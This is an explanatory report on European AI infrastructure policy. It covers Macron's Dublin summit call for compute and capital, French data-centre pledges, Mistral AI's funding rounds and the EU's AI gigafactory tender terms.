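# Macron's call at the Dublin EU summit for compute and capital for European AI firms

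## What AI firms need to compete, and how the EU decides and spends

The leaders of the 27 EU countries held their first dedicated discussion of artificial intelligence at an informal meeting in Dublin on 13 November 2026, Xinhua reported in *EU leaders meet in Dublin to discuss AI, Ukraine peace talks* (2026). The French president, Emmanuel Macron, then wrote on X that Europe must invest more and decide faster so that its AI firms find computing power, capital and customers in Europe. Two days after the meeting, he set a target of one gigawatt of computing capacity before the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years, according to Njeh (2026) in *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*.

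### Compute

A language model, such as those sold by OpenAI or the French firm Mistral AI, consists of a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and a fixed procedure that uses them to predict how a text continues. During training, a computer predicts a piece of text, compares the prediction with the real continuation, slightly adjusts the parameters, and repeats this over trillions of words. Running the model, called inference, uses the parameters without changing them to produce an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training and inference both require compute, the processing power of specialised chips in data centres.

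As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token of training text, and running it takes about two per parameter for every token of output. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would take about 475 years on one chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 17 days on ten thousand such chips. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ operations, or half a second on one chip. A firm that serves a billion such answers a day uses as much computation every 30 days as it took to train the model. Real systems run less efficiently than this calculation assumes.

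Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, take far more than this to train, and those that reason at length before replying generate many more tokens per question. So an AI firm needs a large burst of compute to train a model, then a continuous supply in proportion to its number of customers. A firm with a good model and too few chips has to turn customers away or rent machines, often from a company that sells a competing model.

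These chips are accelerators, also known as GPUs because they began as graphics processors. An ordinary processor handles a few varied tasks at a time. A language model's arithmetic is nearly all multiplying and adding large tables of numbers. Most of those multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip with thousands of simple arithmetic units can do them at the same time. The US firm Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use. During training, thousands of accelerators must exchange results after every step, so developers usually put them on one site with very fast links. Running a model is easier to spread across sites because each request uses only a handful of chips.

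Developers describe the size of a large site by the electrical power it can draw rather than by its number of chips, because one generation of accelerator may do several times the work of the last. For the largest sites, the unit is the gigawatt, or one billion watts. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell accelerators draws roughly 125 kilowatts, or 1.7 kilowatts per chip, and cooling and electrical losses raise that to about 2 kilowatts. At that rate, one gigawatt runs about half a million accelerators. A site that drew a full gigawatt all year would use 8.8 terawatt-hours, about 2% of French electricity consumption and roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor.

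Measuring compute in gigawatts is also practical, because a grid connection of that size can take longer to obtain than the chips. But the figures are hard to compare, since new chips do much more work per gigawatt than old ones, and some developers include cooling while others count only the computers.

### Capital

In 2012 a research team could train AlexNet, the image-recognition model that set off the current wave of AI, on two consumer graphics cards. *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (2025), a paper from the Paris think tank Groupe d'études géopolitiques, starts from that example and argues that neither private firms nor governments can now afford the necessary infrastructure on their own. This is too strong as a general claim, because the largest American technology companies pay for enormous sites out of the profits of older businesses and by borrowing against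 them. It is much closer to true for European AI developers, most of which have no such business behind them.

AI firms struggle with the timing of their spending as well as the amount. A developer pays for land, a grid connection and a building, then for chips, then for months of training, before it has anything to sell. The chips lose value in the meantime. If €100 million of chips stay useful for five years and lose value evenly, they lose €20 million a year, or €30 million by the time of the first sales if those come after eighteen months.

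Who supplies that €100 million, and on what terms, matters a great deal to the firm. Suppose the firm is worth €300 million before it raises the money.

| Form of support | What the firm receives now | What the firm owes | If the firm fails | If the firm grows to be worth €2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | €100 million | The agreed work, but no repayment | The public body has spent €100 million | The owners keep the whole gain |
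| Loan, five years at 6% | €100 million | About €23.7 million a year | The lender recovers what the used chips fetch | The lender still receives about €119 million in all |
| Equity | €100 million | No fixed payments; the investor owns 25% | The investor loses €100 million | The investor's stake is worth €500 million |
| Guaranteed purchase, €30 million a year for five years | Nothing | Computing services every year | The buyer stops paying and looks for another supplier | The buyer still pays €30 million a year |

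The loan is difficult for a young AI firm because the first instalment falls due after twelve months and the first sale comes after eighteen. Equity requires no instalments, which is why investors in risky technology prefer it, but the original owners give up part of the firm. A guaranteed purchase brings no cash on the first day, but it gives a bank a reason to lend, since €30 million a year from a reliable customer covers the €23.7 million instalment and leaves €6.3 million towards electricity and staff. Macron's third demand, for customers, is therefore linked to the other two. The buyer takes on the risk that prices will fall. If the market price of the same computing drops to €20 million a year, the buyer overpays by €10 million a year until the contract ends.

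Equity also determines who controls a successful firm. Half of the equity for late-stage European firms came from outside the EU, according to *AI and EU global competitiveness* (2025), a presentation from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body. The same presentation put the EU's share of the world's high-end GPU capacity at under 10%. In September 2026, France and the Netherlands called for large equity investments in promising European firms, "anchoring them in Europe", according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (2026).

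### Technological sovereignty

A European developer can rent all the compute it can pay for from American cloud companies, and a European hospital or bank can buy an American model. The case for supplying both from within Europe rests on technological sovereignty, which is Europe's ability to use and develop key technologies without depending on foreign suppliers who could cut off access. A European Council note for leaders before the Dublin meeting listed computing, cloud services, chips, software and advanced models among the technologies that non-European providers supply, according to the EconoTimes report *EU Leaders Debate Funding to Build Europe's AI Capacity in Dublin* (2026).

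Self-sufficiency, which means making everything at home, is a much more demanding aim than sovereignty in the sense used here. No country is self-sufficient in AI. Nvidia designs its accelerators in California, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, and TSMC needs lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. Sovereignty can come from a second supplier, a stock of spare parts, or control of something the foreign supplier needs, as Europe has with ASML.

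Dependence on a foreign supplier matters more the sooner a refusal to supply would hurt. Customers who use a foreign company's model over the internet lose it the day the company withdraws it. Accelerators already installed in a European data centre keep working, although the owner may lose software updates and cannot buy replacements. Anyone who has downloaded a model's published parameters can keep using it, wherever it came from. A gigawatt of European-owned Nvidia chips in Europe would therefore add a good deal to sovereignty but very little to self-sufficiency, and would leave Europe exposed a few years later, when the chips need replacing.

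Officials do not always use the word in this sense. According to the IAPP's *EU AI sovereignty top of mind during AIGG EU's opening keynote session*, the EU's 2026 sovereignty package includes support for "sovereign and secure AI models" that European companies train on European data. Here, "sovereign" refers to where the model comes from. The package also backs open-source alternatives in cloud computing and AI, which fit the stricter definition better because nobody can withdraw the software from its users.

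### Who decides in the EU

The European Council and the Council of the EU are separate institutions. The European Council consists of the national leaders, its president (António Costa) and the president of the European Commission. The Council of the EU consists of ministers from the member states, and which ministers attend depends on the subject. The European Council sets the EU's direction, but under Article 15 of the EU treaty it "shall not exercise legislative functions". The Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose laws. Most proposals then need approval from both the ministers and the directly elected European Parliament. National governments keep their own budgets and can support their own firms, within limits on state aid that the Commission enforces.

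At formal meetings, the leaders adopt written conclusions by consensus. Work on the agenda starts five to six weeks ahead, national ambassadors and ministers go through successive drafts, and capitals receive a final version two days before the meeting. Even these conclusions have no legal force, as *European Council Conclusions* (Cloos, 2022) explains, but Jim Cloos, a former senior EU official, calls them a powerful tool. When the leaders "welcome" the Commission's intention to propose something, they are in effect telling it to do so. The text can also record that a government is standing aside. In December 2019, the conclusions set the goal of a climate-neutral EU by 2050 and noted that Poland could not yet commit to carrying it out.

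The Dublin summit was an informal meeting, a step below this. After such meetings, according to the European Council, leaders usually adopt a statement or declaration instead of official conclusions. In *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government*, the Irish presidency gave the purpose of the format as "open political discussion and strategic reflection". Cloos recommends that leaders discuss long-term questions without having to settle the wording, because such talks make later conclusions easier to draft. The drawback is delay, which Macron complained about. The leaders he was appealing to could promise their own governments' money, but they could not pass an EU law or spend from the EU budget at the meeting.

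### The long-term budget

The EU spends under a seven-year plan that caps spending in each policy area. According to the Council of the EU's *The EU's long-term budget*, ministers must adopt the plan unanimously, so a single government can block it, and Parliament can in practice approve or reject the plan but not amend it. Every member state must also ratify an accompanying decision on where the revenue comes from. In 2025 the Commission proposed almost €2 trillion for 2028 to 2034. EU leaders asked for a deal before the end of 2026.

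Within that sum it proposed a European Competitiveness Fund to support industry and technology. The European Parliament's *European Competitiveness Fund*, a summary of the draft law, puts the fund at €234.3 billion, including €125.2 billion for security, defence and space and €51.5 billion for "digital leadership". Over seven years, the digital share averages about €7.4 billion a year for the whole EU, and AI projects would have to compete for it with all other digital projects. The fund could use every form of support in the table. It could also combine grants with loans, and offer guarantees under which the EU budget absorbs part of a lender's losses.

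Some accounts give a much larger figure. Kroet (2025), writing for Euronews, put the fund at €410 billion, including €175.3 billion for Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. Not all of this money is new. *European competitiveness fund* (2025), a European Parliament research briefing that uses a similarly broad count, describes a merger of 14 existing funds.

Parliament and the ministers decide the fund's rules as equals, and unanimity is not required, but the fund's size depends on the overall budget. According to ERA-LEARN's *Council agrees on position on European Competitiveness Fund (ECF)* (2026), the ministers agreed their position on the rules in June 2026 and left the amount to the wider budget talks. The Cypriot presidency had proposed in those talks to cut the fund by around 4%, according to IDDRI's *The EU's multiannual financial framework for 2028-2034* (2026). Even if every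 government agrees on the budget in time, the fund would start only on 1 January 2028, twelve months before Macron's deadline for the gigawatt.

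## French pledges and the position of European AI firms, February 2025 to autumn 2026

Macron's first large response to Europe's shortage of compute was to seek outside investment in France. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI. Most of it was for data centres, and between €30 billion and €50 billion was to come from the United Arab Emirates, according to SiliconANGLE's *France announces €109B investment to boost AI ecosystem* (2025). The French state offered little cash. It had found 35 sites for data centres and could promise a steady supply of nuclear electricity, according to Bird & Bird's *Paris AI Summit*. The European Commission announced its own plan, InvestAI, a day later.

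The Canadian investment firm Brookfield pledged €20 billion. Digital Realty, an American data-centre landlord, said it might spend €6 billion around Paris and in Marseille, and the US fund manager Apollo offered an initial $5 billion for energy projects linked to AI, according to Verdict. The French telecoms group Iliad promised €3 billion. Not all of the money was new, since a list that Radio USA published from figures from the Élysée and the companies includes €1.2 billion that Amazon had pledged the previous May. The total was also uncertain, because the gap between the top and bottom of the Emirati range is nearly a fifth of the €109 billion.

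Macron called the €109 billion "at the right scale" compared with recent American announcements, according to Capacity's *France secures €109bn AI investment to counter Stargate and US tech dominance*. He was referring to Stargate, under which OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle intended to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. The comparison is fair per head, at about $1,600 in France and $1,500 in the United States, but Stargate was only one of several American building programmes. The Groupe d'études géopolitiques estimated in the same month that France needed 5 to 6 gigawatts of AI computing by 2028 just to reach a tenth of American capacity, at a cost of €250 billion to €300 billion. At that price, about €50 billion a gigawatt, Macron's €109 billion would pay for a little over 2 gigawatts.

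### The projects

The pledges kept growing. Choose France is a yearly summit at which Macron courts foreign companies. Its June 2026 meeting at Versailles brought in €93 billion across all industries, more than the €87 billion of the previous eight years together, according to Choose France's *Dossier de presse* (2026). AI data centres accounted for most of it. The largest projects were these:

| Investors | Site | Planned power | Announced sum | Planned date |
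|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoftBank (Japan) | Dunkirk, Le Bosquel and Bouchain, in the north | 3.1 GW | €45 billion | 2031 |
| SoftBank | Elsewhere in France | 1.9 GW | Up to €30 billion | None given |
| MGX (UAE), Bpifrance, Mistral AI and Nvidia | Fouju, south-east of Paris | 1.4 GW | €8.5 billion at launch | First phase early 2028 |
| The same four | A second site | Part of a 3 GW national target | About €7.5 billion | None given |
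| Brookfield (Canada) | Cambrai and Escaudain, in the north | 0.7 GW initial connection at Escaudain | Up to €30 billion | 2030 for the first €20 billion |
| Verne (UK) and Ardian (France) | Paris region | 0.5 GW | Up to €5 billion | First half around 2030 |
| Nebius (Netherlands) | Béthune, in the north | 0.24 GW | Over €8 billion | First phase 2026, complete 2027 |

The total is uncertain. ActuIA describes the €93 billion as a sum of maximum amounts and notes that only €10 billion of Brookfield's €30 billion was new. But the maximum new amounts for the projects announced in June add up to more than €105 billion, so the official total must count at least one of them at less than its maximum. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) gives the higher figure, along with about 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. It also reports that officials and investors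 have warned that grid limits and permits could delay delivery.

The pledged sums also buy different things. Nebius, which rents out AI computing, plans to spend about €33 billion per gigawatt, compared with €14.5 billion for SoftBank's first three sites and €10 billion for the Verne and Ardian campus. Nebius's figure probably includes the chips, because it will run them itself, while the others mostly cover land, buildings, power and cooling, and leave tenants to supply the expensive chips. If so, the cheaper projects will add to Europe's compute only when tenants who can afford the chips move in. The sums quoted for Fouju vary in the same way. RCR Wireless News' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners* gives €8.5 billion, while an AFP report carried in TerraDaily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* describes a €50 billion project.

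### What had been built by autumn 2026

French progress on data centres up to autumn 2026 was mostly in securing sites, grid connections and building permits, the steps needed before chips can be installed. In January 2026 the government counted 63 suitable sites, 26 of which had a developer. Developers sought 28.6 gigawatts of power in total and had secured 5.8, meaning they had a site and a commitment to connect it, according to the Ministère délégué chargé de l'Intelligence artificielle et du Numérique's *Rencontres des Centres de données* (2026). By June, 11 of the 13 companies that had announced projects at the 2025 summits had at least one site.

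Later official figures conflict. The June press kit from the investment agency Business France gives the secured power as 6 gigawatts on one page and 15 on another. *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026), an article on the partisan Breton news site Breizh-Info, reports that the think tank The Shift Project found data-centre projects had reserved 5 gigawatts at the end of 2024, 14 in November 2025 and nearly 21 in October 2026. The larger numbers probably cover every project with a right to connect to the grid, and the smaller ones only those that also have a site. Neither count measures how many accelerators are running.

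RTE, the French high-voltage grid operator, set up a fast-track procedure that cuts the wait for a very large connection to three or four years. The first five sites are Le Bosquel, Escaudain, Fouju, Dunkirk and Montereau, with a combined initial capacity of 3.8 gigawatts. RTE aims to connect them in 2028 or 2029. A law of May 2026 also lets the government class large data centres as projects of major national interest. The state can then amend local planning documents itself, move a project up the queue for power and make it easier to obtain exemptions from rules on protected species.

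The project at Fouju, a village of 650 people, is the furthest along of the very large ones. The four partners announced their joint venture, Campus IA, in May 2025. They signed the first fast-track connection agreement with RTE in January 2026, and archaeologists began digging in May. The project received its environmental permits on 29 July and its building permit on 28 August. Construction started in September and the first phase is due in early 2028, according to *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (2026), the timetable of the local authority, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. The June press kit had already described the campus as under construction. World Construction Network reports that the builder, Eiffage, has a contract for a site that may hold up to 12 data-centre buildings.

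Building work on the project, which had the president's backing and a priority grid connection, began sixteen months after the announcement. That is quick by French standards, but slow for anyone who needs chips this year. The courts may delay the project further. Environmental associations have lodged six legal challenges against it, according to Le Fil IA's *L'Institut Paris Région prévient que la puissance des data centers franciliens pourrait* (2026), which summarises a report in Le Monde.

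Electricity is France's best argument, though a weaker one than it looks. The country produces more electricity than it uses, and over 95% of its output is low-carbon. But The Shift Project's *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026) argues that an annual surplus does not guarantee a connection in a given place or power at a given hour, and that the surplus could disappear by 2035 as cars, heating and factories switch to electricity. In its high scenario, data centres would use 80 terawatt-hours in 2035, twice as much as all French transport would use once electrified. That is an average draw of about 9 gigawatts, less than half of what projects have reserved, so even this scenario assumes that many projects never open or never run at full power. Unused reservations still matter because they can keep a factory from getting the grid capacity it needs to replace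 its gas furnace, a conflict that LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) describes.

### Whose compute is it?

French firms hold only 9% of the data-centre capacity reserved in France, according to the same Shift Project figures in Breizh-Info. *Data centers en France* (Kloetzli, 2026) cites a Commission forecast that Amazon, Microsoft and Google will operate 65% of Europe's data centres by 2028. Campus IA, whose owners include a French state bank and Mistral, is not intended only for European developers either. Its director, Thibaud Desfossés, welcomed the grid agreement in a press release from RTE (2026) and described a platform to serve the needs of the big players in cloud computing and AI. The largest cloud companies are American.

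There are reasonable arguments for foreign-funded data centres. Foreign investors bear the risk that a building stands empty, French suppliers such as Schneider Electric get orders, and a data centre in Dunkirk is subject to French law. The machines would also remain on French soil in a crisis. But a developer such as Mistral gains compute from a foreign-owned site only if it can outbid the other tenants, which requires capital. Stanciuc (2026), in *France hosts the G7 with an AI pitch*, described Macron's offer as "built on other people's billions". In November 2026 a version of Choose France for French companies brought in nearly €15 billion (Euronews, *Nearly €15 billion in new investments announced at all-French Choose France summit*, 2026), whereas SoftBank alone had pledged up to five times as much in June.

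### How Macron's argument changed

Macron's case at the Paris summit in February 2025 rested on electricity. Playing on Donald Trump's promise to "drill, baby, drill", he said France could offer "plug, baby, plug". He promised to build data centres with the urgency France had brought to rebuilding Notre-Dame cathedral in five years, and said Europe had to simplify its rules to get back in step with the rest of the world. He also urged French people to use Mistral's chatbot, an early form of the demand for European customers, but most of the investors he presented were foreign.

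By November 2025 Macron was putting more weight on who supplies the technology. At a Franco-German summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin, he argued for European preference, under which public bodies would favour European suppliers. He warned that if all the leading companies were American or Chinese, Europe could have the best regulation in the world but nothing of its own to regulate. At the summit, France and Germany also asked for a delay to some of the EU's AI rules.

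In February 2026, Macron called for joint EU borrowing in an interview with several European newspapers. The EU would sell bonds backed by all its members, as it had after the pandemic, and spend the money on AI, quantum computing, defence and clean energy. He estimated that Europe needed about €1.2 trillion a year in public and private investment. The German government opposed joint borrowing. France's high debts help explain both why it favours borrowing through the EU and why countries that would back the bonds are reluctant.

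France continued to invite foreign investors while making these arguments. In *France 2030* (2026), the French government's investment office, the Secrétariat général pour l'investissement, spoke in May 2026 of building a third bloc in AI. Less than three weeks later, Macron welcomed billions in investment from SoftBank at Versailles. After the Dublin summit he tried to combine the two approaches. Njeh reports that he called for a common European strategy for building data centres, with part of the computing capacity reserved for European players. With this new condition, he tacitly admitted that a data centre in France does not by itself help a French developer. In explaining what the capacity was for, he named only Mistral, saying it would allow the company to "stay in the competition" or even go further.

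### Mistral AI

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Many of its models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters. The company has raised almost €5.8 billion in five rounds.

| Date | Amount raised | Lead investor | Value of the company afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
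| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | Just under €2 billion |
| June 2024 | €600 million, part of it debt | General Catalyst (US) | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML (Netherlands) | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung Electronics (South Korea) | Over €21 billion |

Mistral's 2025 funding round was its first led by a European investor. ASML, which is also a customer, put in €1.3 billion for about 11% of the company. In *Mistral is in funding talks at a €20bn valuation*, Dina (2026) reported talks in June 2026 at nearly double the 2025 valuation. Mistral closed the deal in September and, in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, called it the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. The valuation includes the €3 billion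 raised, so that money bought at most about 14% of the firm, in addition to the shares that participating investors already held. The shares that existed before the round were worth some €18 billion, about 50% more than a year earlier.

Samsung led Mistral's €3bn funding round, and the Scaleup Europe Fund co-led it. The European Commission set up the fund, and the Swedish investment firm EQT manages it. In *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*, Stanciuc (2026) highlights the fund's role. The Grand Duchy of Luxembourg also bought shares, and the French state bank Bpifrance added to its stake. European public money was therefore already going into Mistral, the firm Macron named, two months before he asked Europe to provide capital for its AI firms. American money was too, with BlackRock joining existing shareholders such as Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz.

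Mistral earns more from companies and governments than from the public. It has over 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC, and operates in 20 countries. Early in 2026 its annualised revenue (the latest month's sales multiplied by twelve) passed $400 million, up from about $20 million a year earlier. Its customers are largely buying control over the models they use. A bank, for example, can run an open-weight model on its own machines, train it further on its own documents and keep using it if Mistral goes bankrupt or changes its prices. This gives the bank considerable sovereignty, although its machines still contain Nvidia chips.

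Mistral has also borrowed to supply more of its own compute, raising $830 million from a group of banks in March 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia accelerators for a 44-megawatt data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris. In February it had announced a €1.2 billion data-centre project in Sweden, and it aimed for 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Banks would probably not have lent to Mistral on those terms in 2023, when it had no sales to cover the repayments. Its holding in Campus IA could bring much more capacity, but not before 2028.

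Mistral's models are respectable but do not lead. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. On LMArena, a website where people vote between the answers of two unnamed models, it entered in sixth place among open-weight models, behind several Chinese ones. The ranking measures which answers people like and is a poor guide to how a model performs on long programming jobs or in use at a bank. Still, Mistral has chosen to compete in open-weight models, and Chinese developers also give theirs away.

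Other European firms have taken different routes. Aleph Alpha, a German developer that announced more than $500 million of funding in 2023, stopped competing to build leading general models in 2024 and turned to helping companies and public bodies use models from any developer. Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and listed on the American Nasdaq exchange, sells compute. Its largest contract of 2025 was a $17.4 billion agreement to supply Microsoft from a data centre in New Jersey. Nebius had no trouble finding capital once it had that contract, which supports Macron's view that orders matter as much as grants, although both the customer and the site were American.

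### The distance to the United States and China

At the end of 2025, OpenAI's annualised revenue was above $20 billion, about fifty times what Mistral reported a few weeks later. OpenAI was then using about 1.9 gigawatts of compute, about forty times the capacity of Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel. SoftBank alone had invested over $30 billion in OpenAI by June 2026, for an 11% stake, and had agreed to invest $30 billion more during the year, according to GDN Online's *France attracts $108bn foreign investment*. The first $30 billion is between eight and nine times Mistral's record funding round.

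Each of these gaps widens the others, because a developer with fifty times the revenue can rent more chips, serve more customers and borrow against its income. But Mistral's revenue had been growing much faster in percentage terms, from a very low base. It doesn't need to match OpenAI's spending to sell a bank a model that the bank can keep, but the model must be close enough in quality to OpenAI's that the bank doesn't give up too much for control.

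DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that grew out of a hedge fund, trained its V3 model for relatively little money. It used 2,048 Nvidia chips in late 2024 and put the cost of the final run at $5.6 million, which excludes salaries, earlier experiments, the purchase of the chips and the cost of serving users. By the usual rule of thumb, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (37 billion parameters in use at a time, 14.8 trillion tokens), which was well within Mistral's means. A European firm could therefore have trained a model of that class, so a shortage of chips cannot be the whole reason why none did.

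China's start-ups are not much richer than Mistral either. Two of the best known, Zhipu and MiniMax, each raised somewhat over half a billion dollars when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, a fraction of what Mistral raised that September. The difference is the big companies around them. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, the Chinese internet group Alibaba said it would spend 380 billion yuan, about €50 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years. That was nearly half of Macron's total, and Alibaba also had its own models to run on the machines and customers to sell them to. Europe has no such company, which is why French officials spend so much time assembling consortia.

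The most useful public dataset for comparing regions comes from the research group Epoch AI, which gathered public records on about 500 AI supercomputers and estimated the performance of each from the number and type of its chips. In March 2025 the United States had about 75% of the recorded performance and China about 15%. The rest of the world, including Europe, had about 10%, which is consistent with the EESC's figure of under 10% for the EU. These shares are rough because the records covered only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity and Chinese owners disclose less than American ones. The shares are also based on where each machine is located, so if SoftBank fills its sites in northern France with chips and rents them all to American companies, the capacity counted as European will rise by several gigawatts without adding to Mistral's supply.

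European researchers can also use public supercomputers, but these are in heavy demand. Demand for Jean Zay, the French state's main supercomputer for AI, was about five times supply in 2025, according to GENCI, the public body that provides France's national supercomputers.

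## The EU plan for AI gigafactories and why it was late

In February 2025 the European Commission announced InvestAI, a programme to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including private money that public money is supposed to attract. Of that, €20 billion was for AI gigafactories, data centres large enough to train frontier models. When EU leaders met in Dublin 21 months later, nobody had won a contract to build one. According to *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026), the dispute over the EU's next long-term budget had held up the plan.

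### The existing AI factories

The EU already funds AI factories, which are smaller than the planned gigafactories. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries pay for shared supercomputers, oversees 19 of them. Each combines a public supercomputer with staff who help people use it. Start-ups and small firms get that help free, and researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on the machines, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). Thirteen smaller centres, called antennas, complement the factories.

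The most powerful AI factory, built around the JUPITER supercomputer in Germany, has the equivalent of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 accelerators. EuroHPC JU measures all these sites in H100s, a chip from 2022, so a site can reach a given figure with fewer of the newest chips. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3 on 3,000 accelerators of a similar class, so JUPITER is in principle large enough to train such a model. But many users share JUPITER, and they get time on it project by project, so it is poorly suited to running a commercial chatbot around the clock.

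The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) describes the best AI factories as suited mainly to "middle-range AI models". According to the regulation, the next frontier models are expected to need three to four times as many advanced processors on one site. It defines a gigafactory as a facility for every stage of a very large model, from development to large-scale inference. A start-up could therefore develop a prototype with free help at an AI factory, then rent a gigafactory to train the full model and serve its customers.

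### From the announcement to the call

The Commission first planned three to five gigafactories with 100,000 AI chips each. It invited non-binding expressions of interest and received 76 by the June 2025 deadline, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025).

EuroHPC JU had no legal power to support gigafactories, so its founding law had to change. The amendment was on the table in July 2025, as EUbusiness reported, and ministers adopted it as Regulation 2026/150 on 16 January 2026. EuroHPC JU opened the call for tenders on 30 July 2026. By then the plan had grown to as many as seven sites in two sizes, with these terms in EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026):

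| | Medium-scale site | Large-scale site |
|---|---|---|
| Number planned | 4 | 3 |
| Minimum accelerators at opening (H100 equivalents) | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum accelerators after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum power for computing after expansion | 120 megawatts | 150 megawatts |
| EU money in the first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money for the expansion | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
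| National money | At least as much as the EU | At least as much as the EU |

The minimum power requirements for all seven gigafactories after expansion add up to 930 megawatts, so a single site does not need a gigawatt despite the name. At opening, a medium-scale site could be barely larger than JUPITER, and a large-scale site about 1.7 times its size. The sites would reach three or four times JUPITER's size only after the expansion, which the EU does not yet have the money to fund.

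### What €30 billion would pay for

*Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid* (Stan, 2026) put the total on the opening day at about €30 billion, with €10 billion from the EU and member states and €20 billion from private investors. That is about €4.3 billion for each of the seven sites. The official estimate is at least €4 billion to €5 billion per site, or €28 billion to €35 billion in all. The total is therefore enough only if costs stay near the bottom of that range. AION, a French group of bidders, expects its site alone to cost €10 billion, according to *French consortium to bid for EU's AI datacentre fund* (Crellin and Marchandon, 2026).

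The EU also caps its contribution to each site at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, which excludes the building and general utilities. To receive the EU's full €5 billion, the seven groups would have to spend about €29.4 billion on equipment (€5 billion ÷ 0.17). Buildings and power connections would then push the total well above €30 billion. If €30 billion has to cover those too, the matched public contribution must be less than €10 billion.

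To get the maximum EU support, groups will probably have to build well beyond the minimum size. A large-scale site needs €5.9 billion of equipment to receive the full €1 billion, which is €59,000 per H100 equivalent at the minimum of 100,000. Mistral's loan of March 2026 came to about $60,000 per accelerator, but each of those newer chips is equivalent to two or more H100s, which makes it at most about $30,000 per H100 equivalent.

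Only a small part of the public money was certain when the call opened. The EU had committed €1 billion, with €400 million for medium-scale sites and €600 million for large ones. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, and EuroHPC JU cannot award it before 2028. If member states match the first billion, the committed public money comes to €2 billion, one fifteenth of the headline total. The EU's committed share had not changed by December 2026. In November, EuroHPC JU extended the deadline for medium-scale sites but did not change the call documents, according to its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026).

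### Paying for construction or buying computing time

The regulation allows two forms of public support. The EU and the host country can make a direct contribution, paying for part of the equipment at the start, or they can buy computing time (called off-take), paying in instalments over about five years once the site is running. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, an earlier guide for governments and bidders, describes both and would have let each group choose, with public bodies receiving computing time in return either way. In the July call, EuroHPC JU offered only to buy computing time.

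In its first phase, a large-scale site would receive €400 million, half from the EU and half from the host country, or €80 million a year for five years. As a direct contribution, the money would be available to buy accelerators. Under the purchase model, the group must first raise the whole cost of the site itself, although the promised payments help it borrow. The payments begin when the site opens, up to 18 months after the contract is signed. An investor who requires a return of 8% a year would value them at about €285 million on the day of signing.

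The purchase model protects taxpayers because public bodies owe nothing for computing time if a site never opens, whereas the group might already have spent a direct contribution. However, the public bodies take on the risk of falling prices. Bidders must quote hourly prices for the whole contract, and the price per unit of performance cannot rise for the expansion, but these terms do not require the price to fall if market prices do.

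### Who owns a site and who may use it

The group of companies that wins a contract finances, builds and operates the gigafactory. The EU and member states buy time on its machines but receive no shares in it. A public governance body must approve any substantial change in ownership and monitors the types of users.

European investors must control the lead company, called the coordinator, and an entity established in a member state must host the site. Other members of the group can come from any country in the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies that includes the United States. Core operations must stay in the EU and under the law of a member state. These rules offer real protection against a foreign government's demands for data, though the accelerators will mostly be American.

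Public bodies buy computing time for researchers, public administrations, small firms and others. Part of it comes as a managed platform for developing models, and the rest as ready-made models and AI services for users without specialist staff. This publicly bought time will probably be less than a third of a site's capacity, because combined EU and matching national payments cannot exceed 34% of the equipment cost, and the price of computing time also has to cover electricity, buildings and staff. A government can buy more, but then state-aid rules apply.

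The group can sell the remaining capacity to customers anywhere in the world, subject to screening. A European developer such as Mistral could rent some of it, but would have to compete with those customers on price, much as it would at a foreign-owned data centre in France.

### Public money as guaranteed demand

Open Future, a European think tank that works on digital public infrastructure, objects to the right to sell to anyone. In *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), it argues that public purchases guarantee only part of a site's revenue, so bidders have to show that they can find other customers, for example with letters of intent. Few customers can commit to buying so much compute, and the most likely are hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

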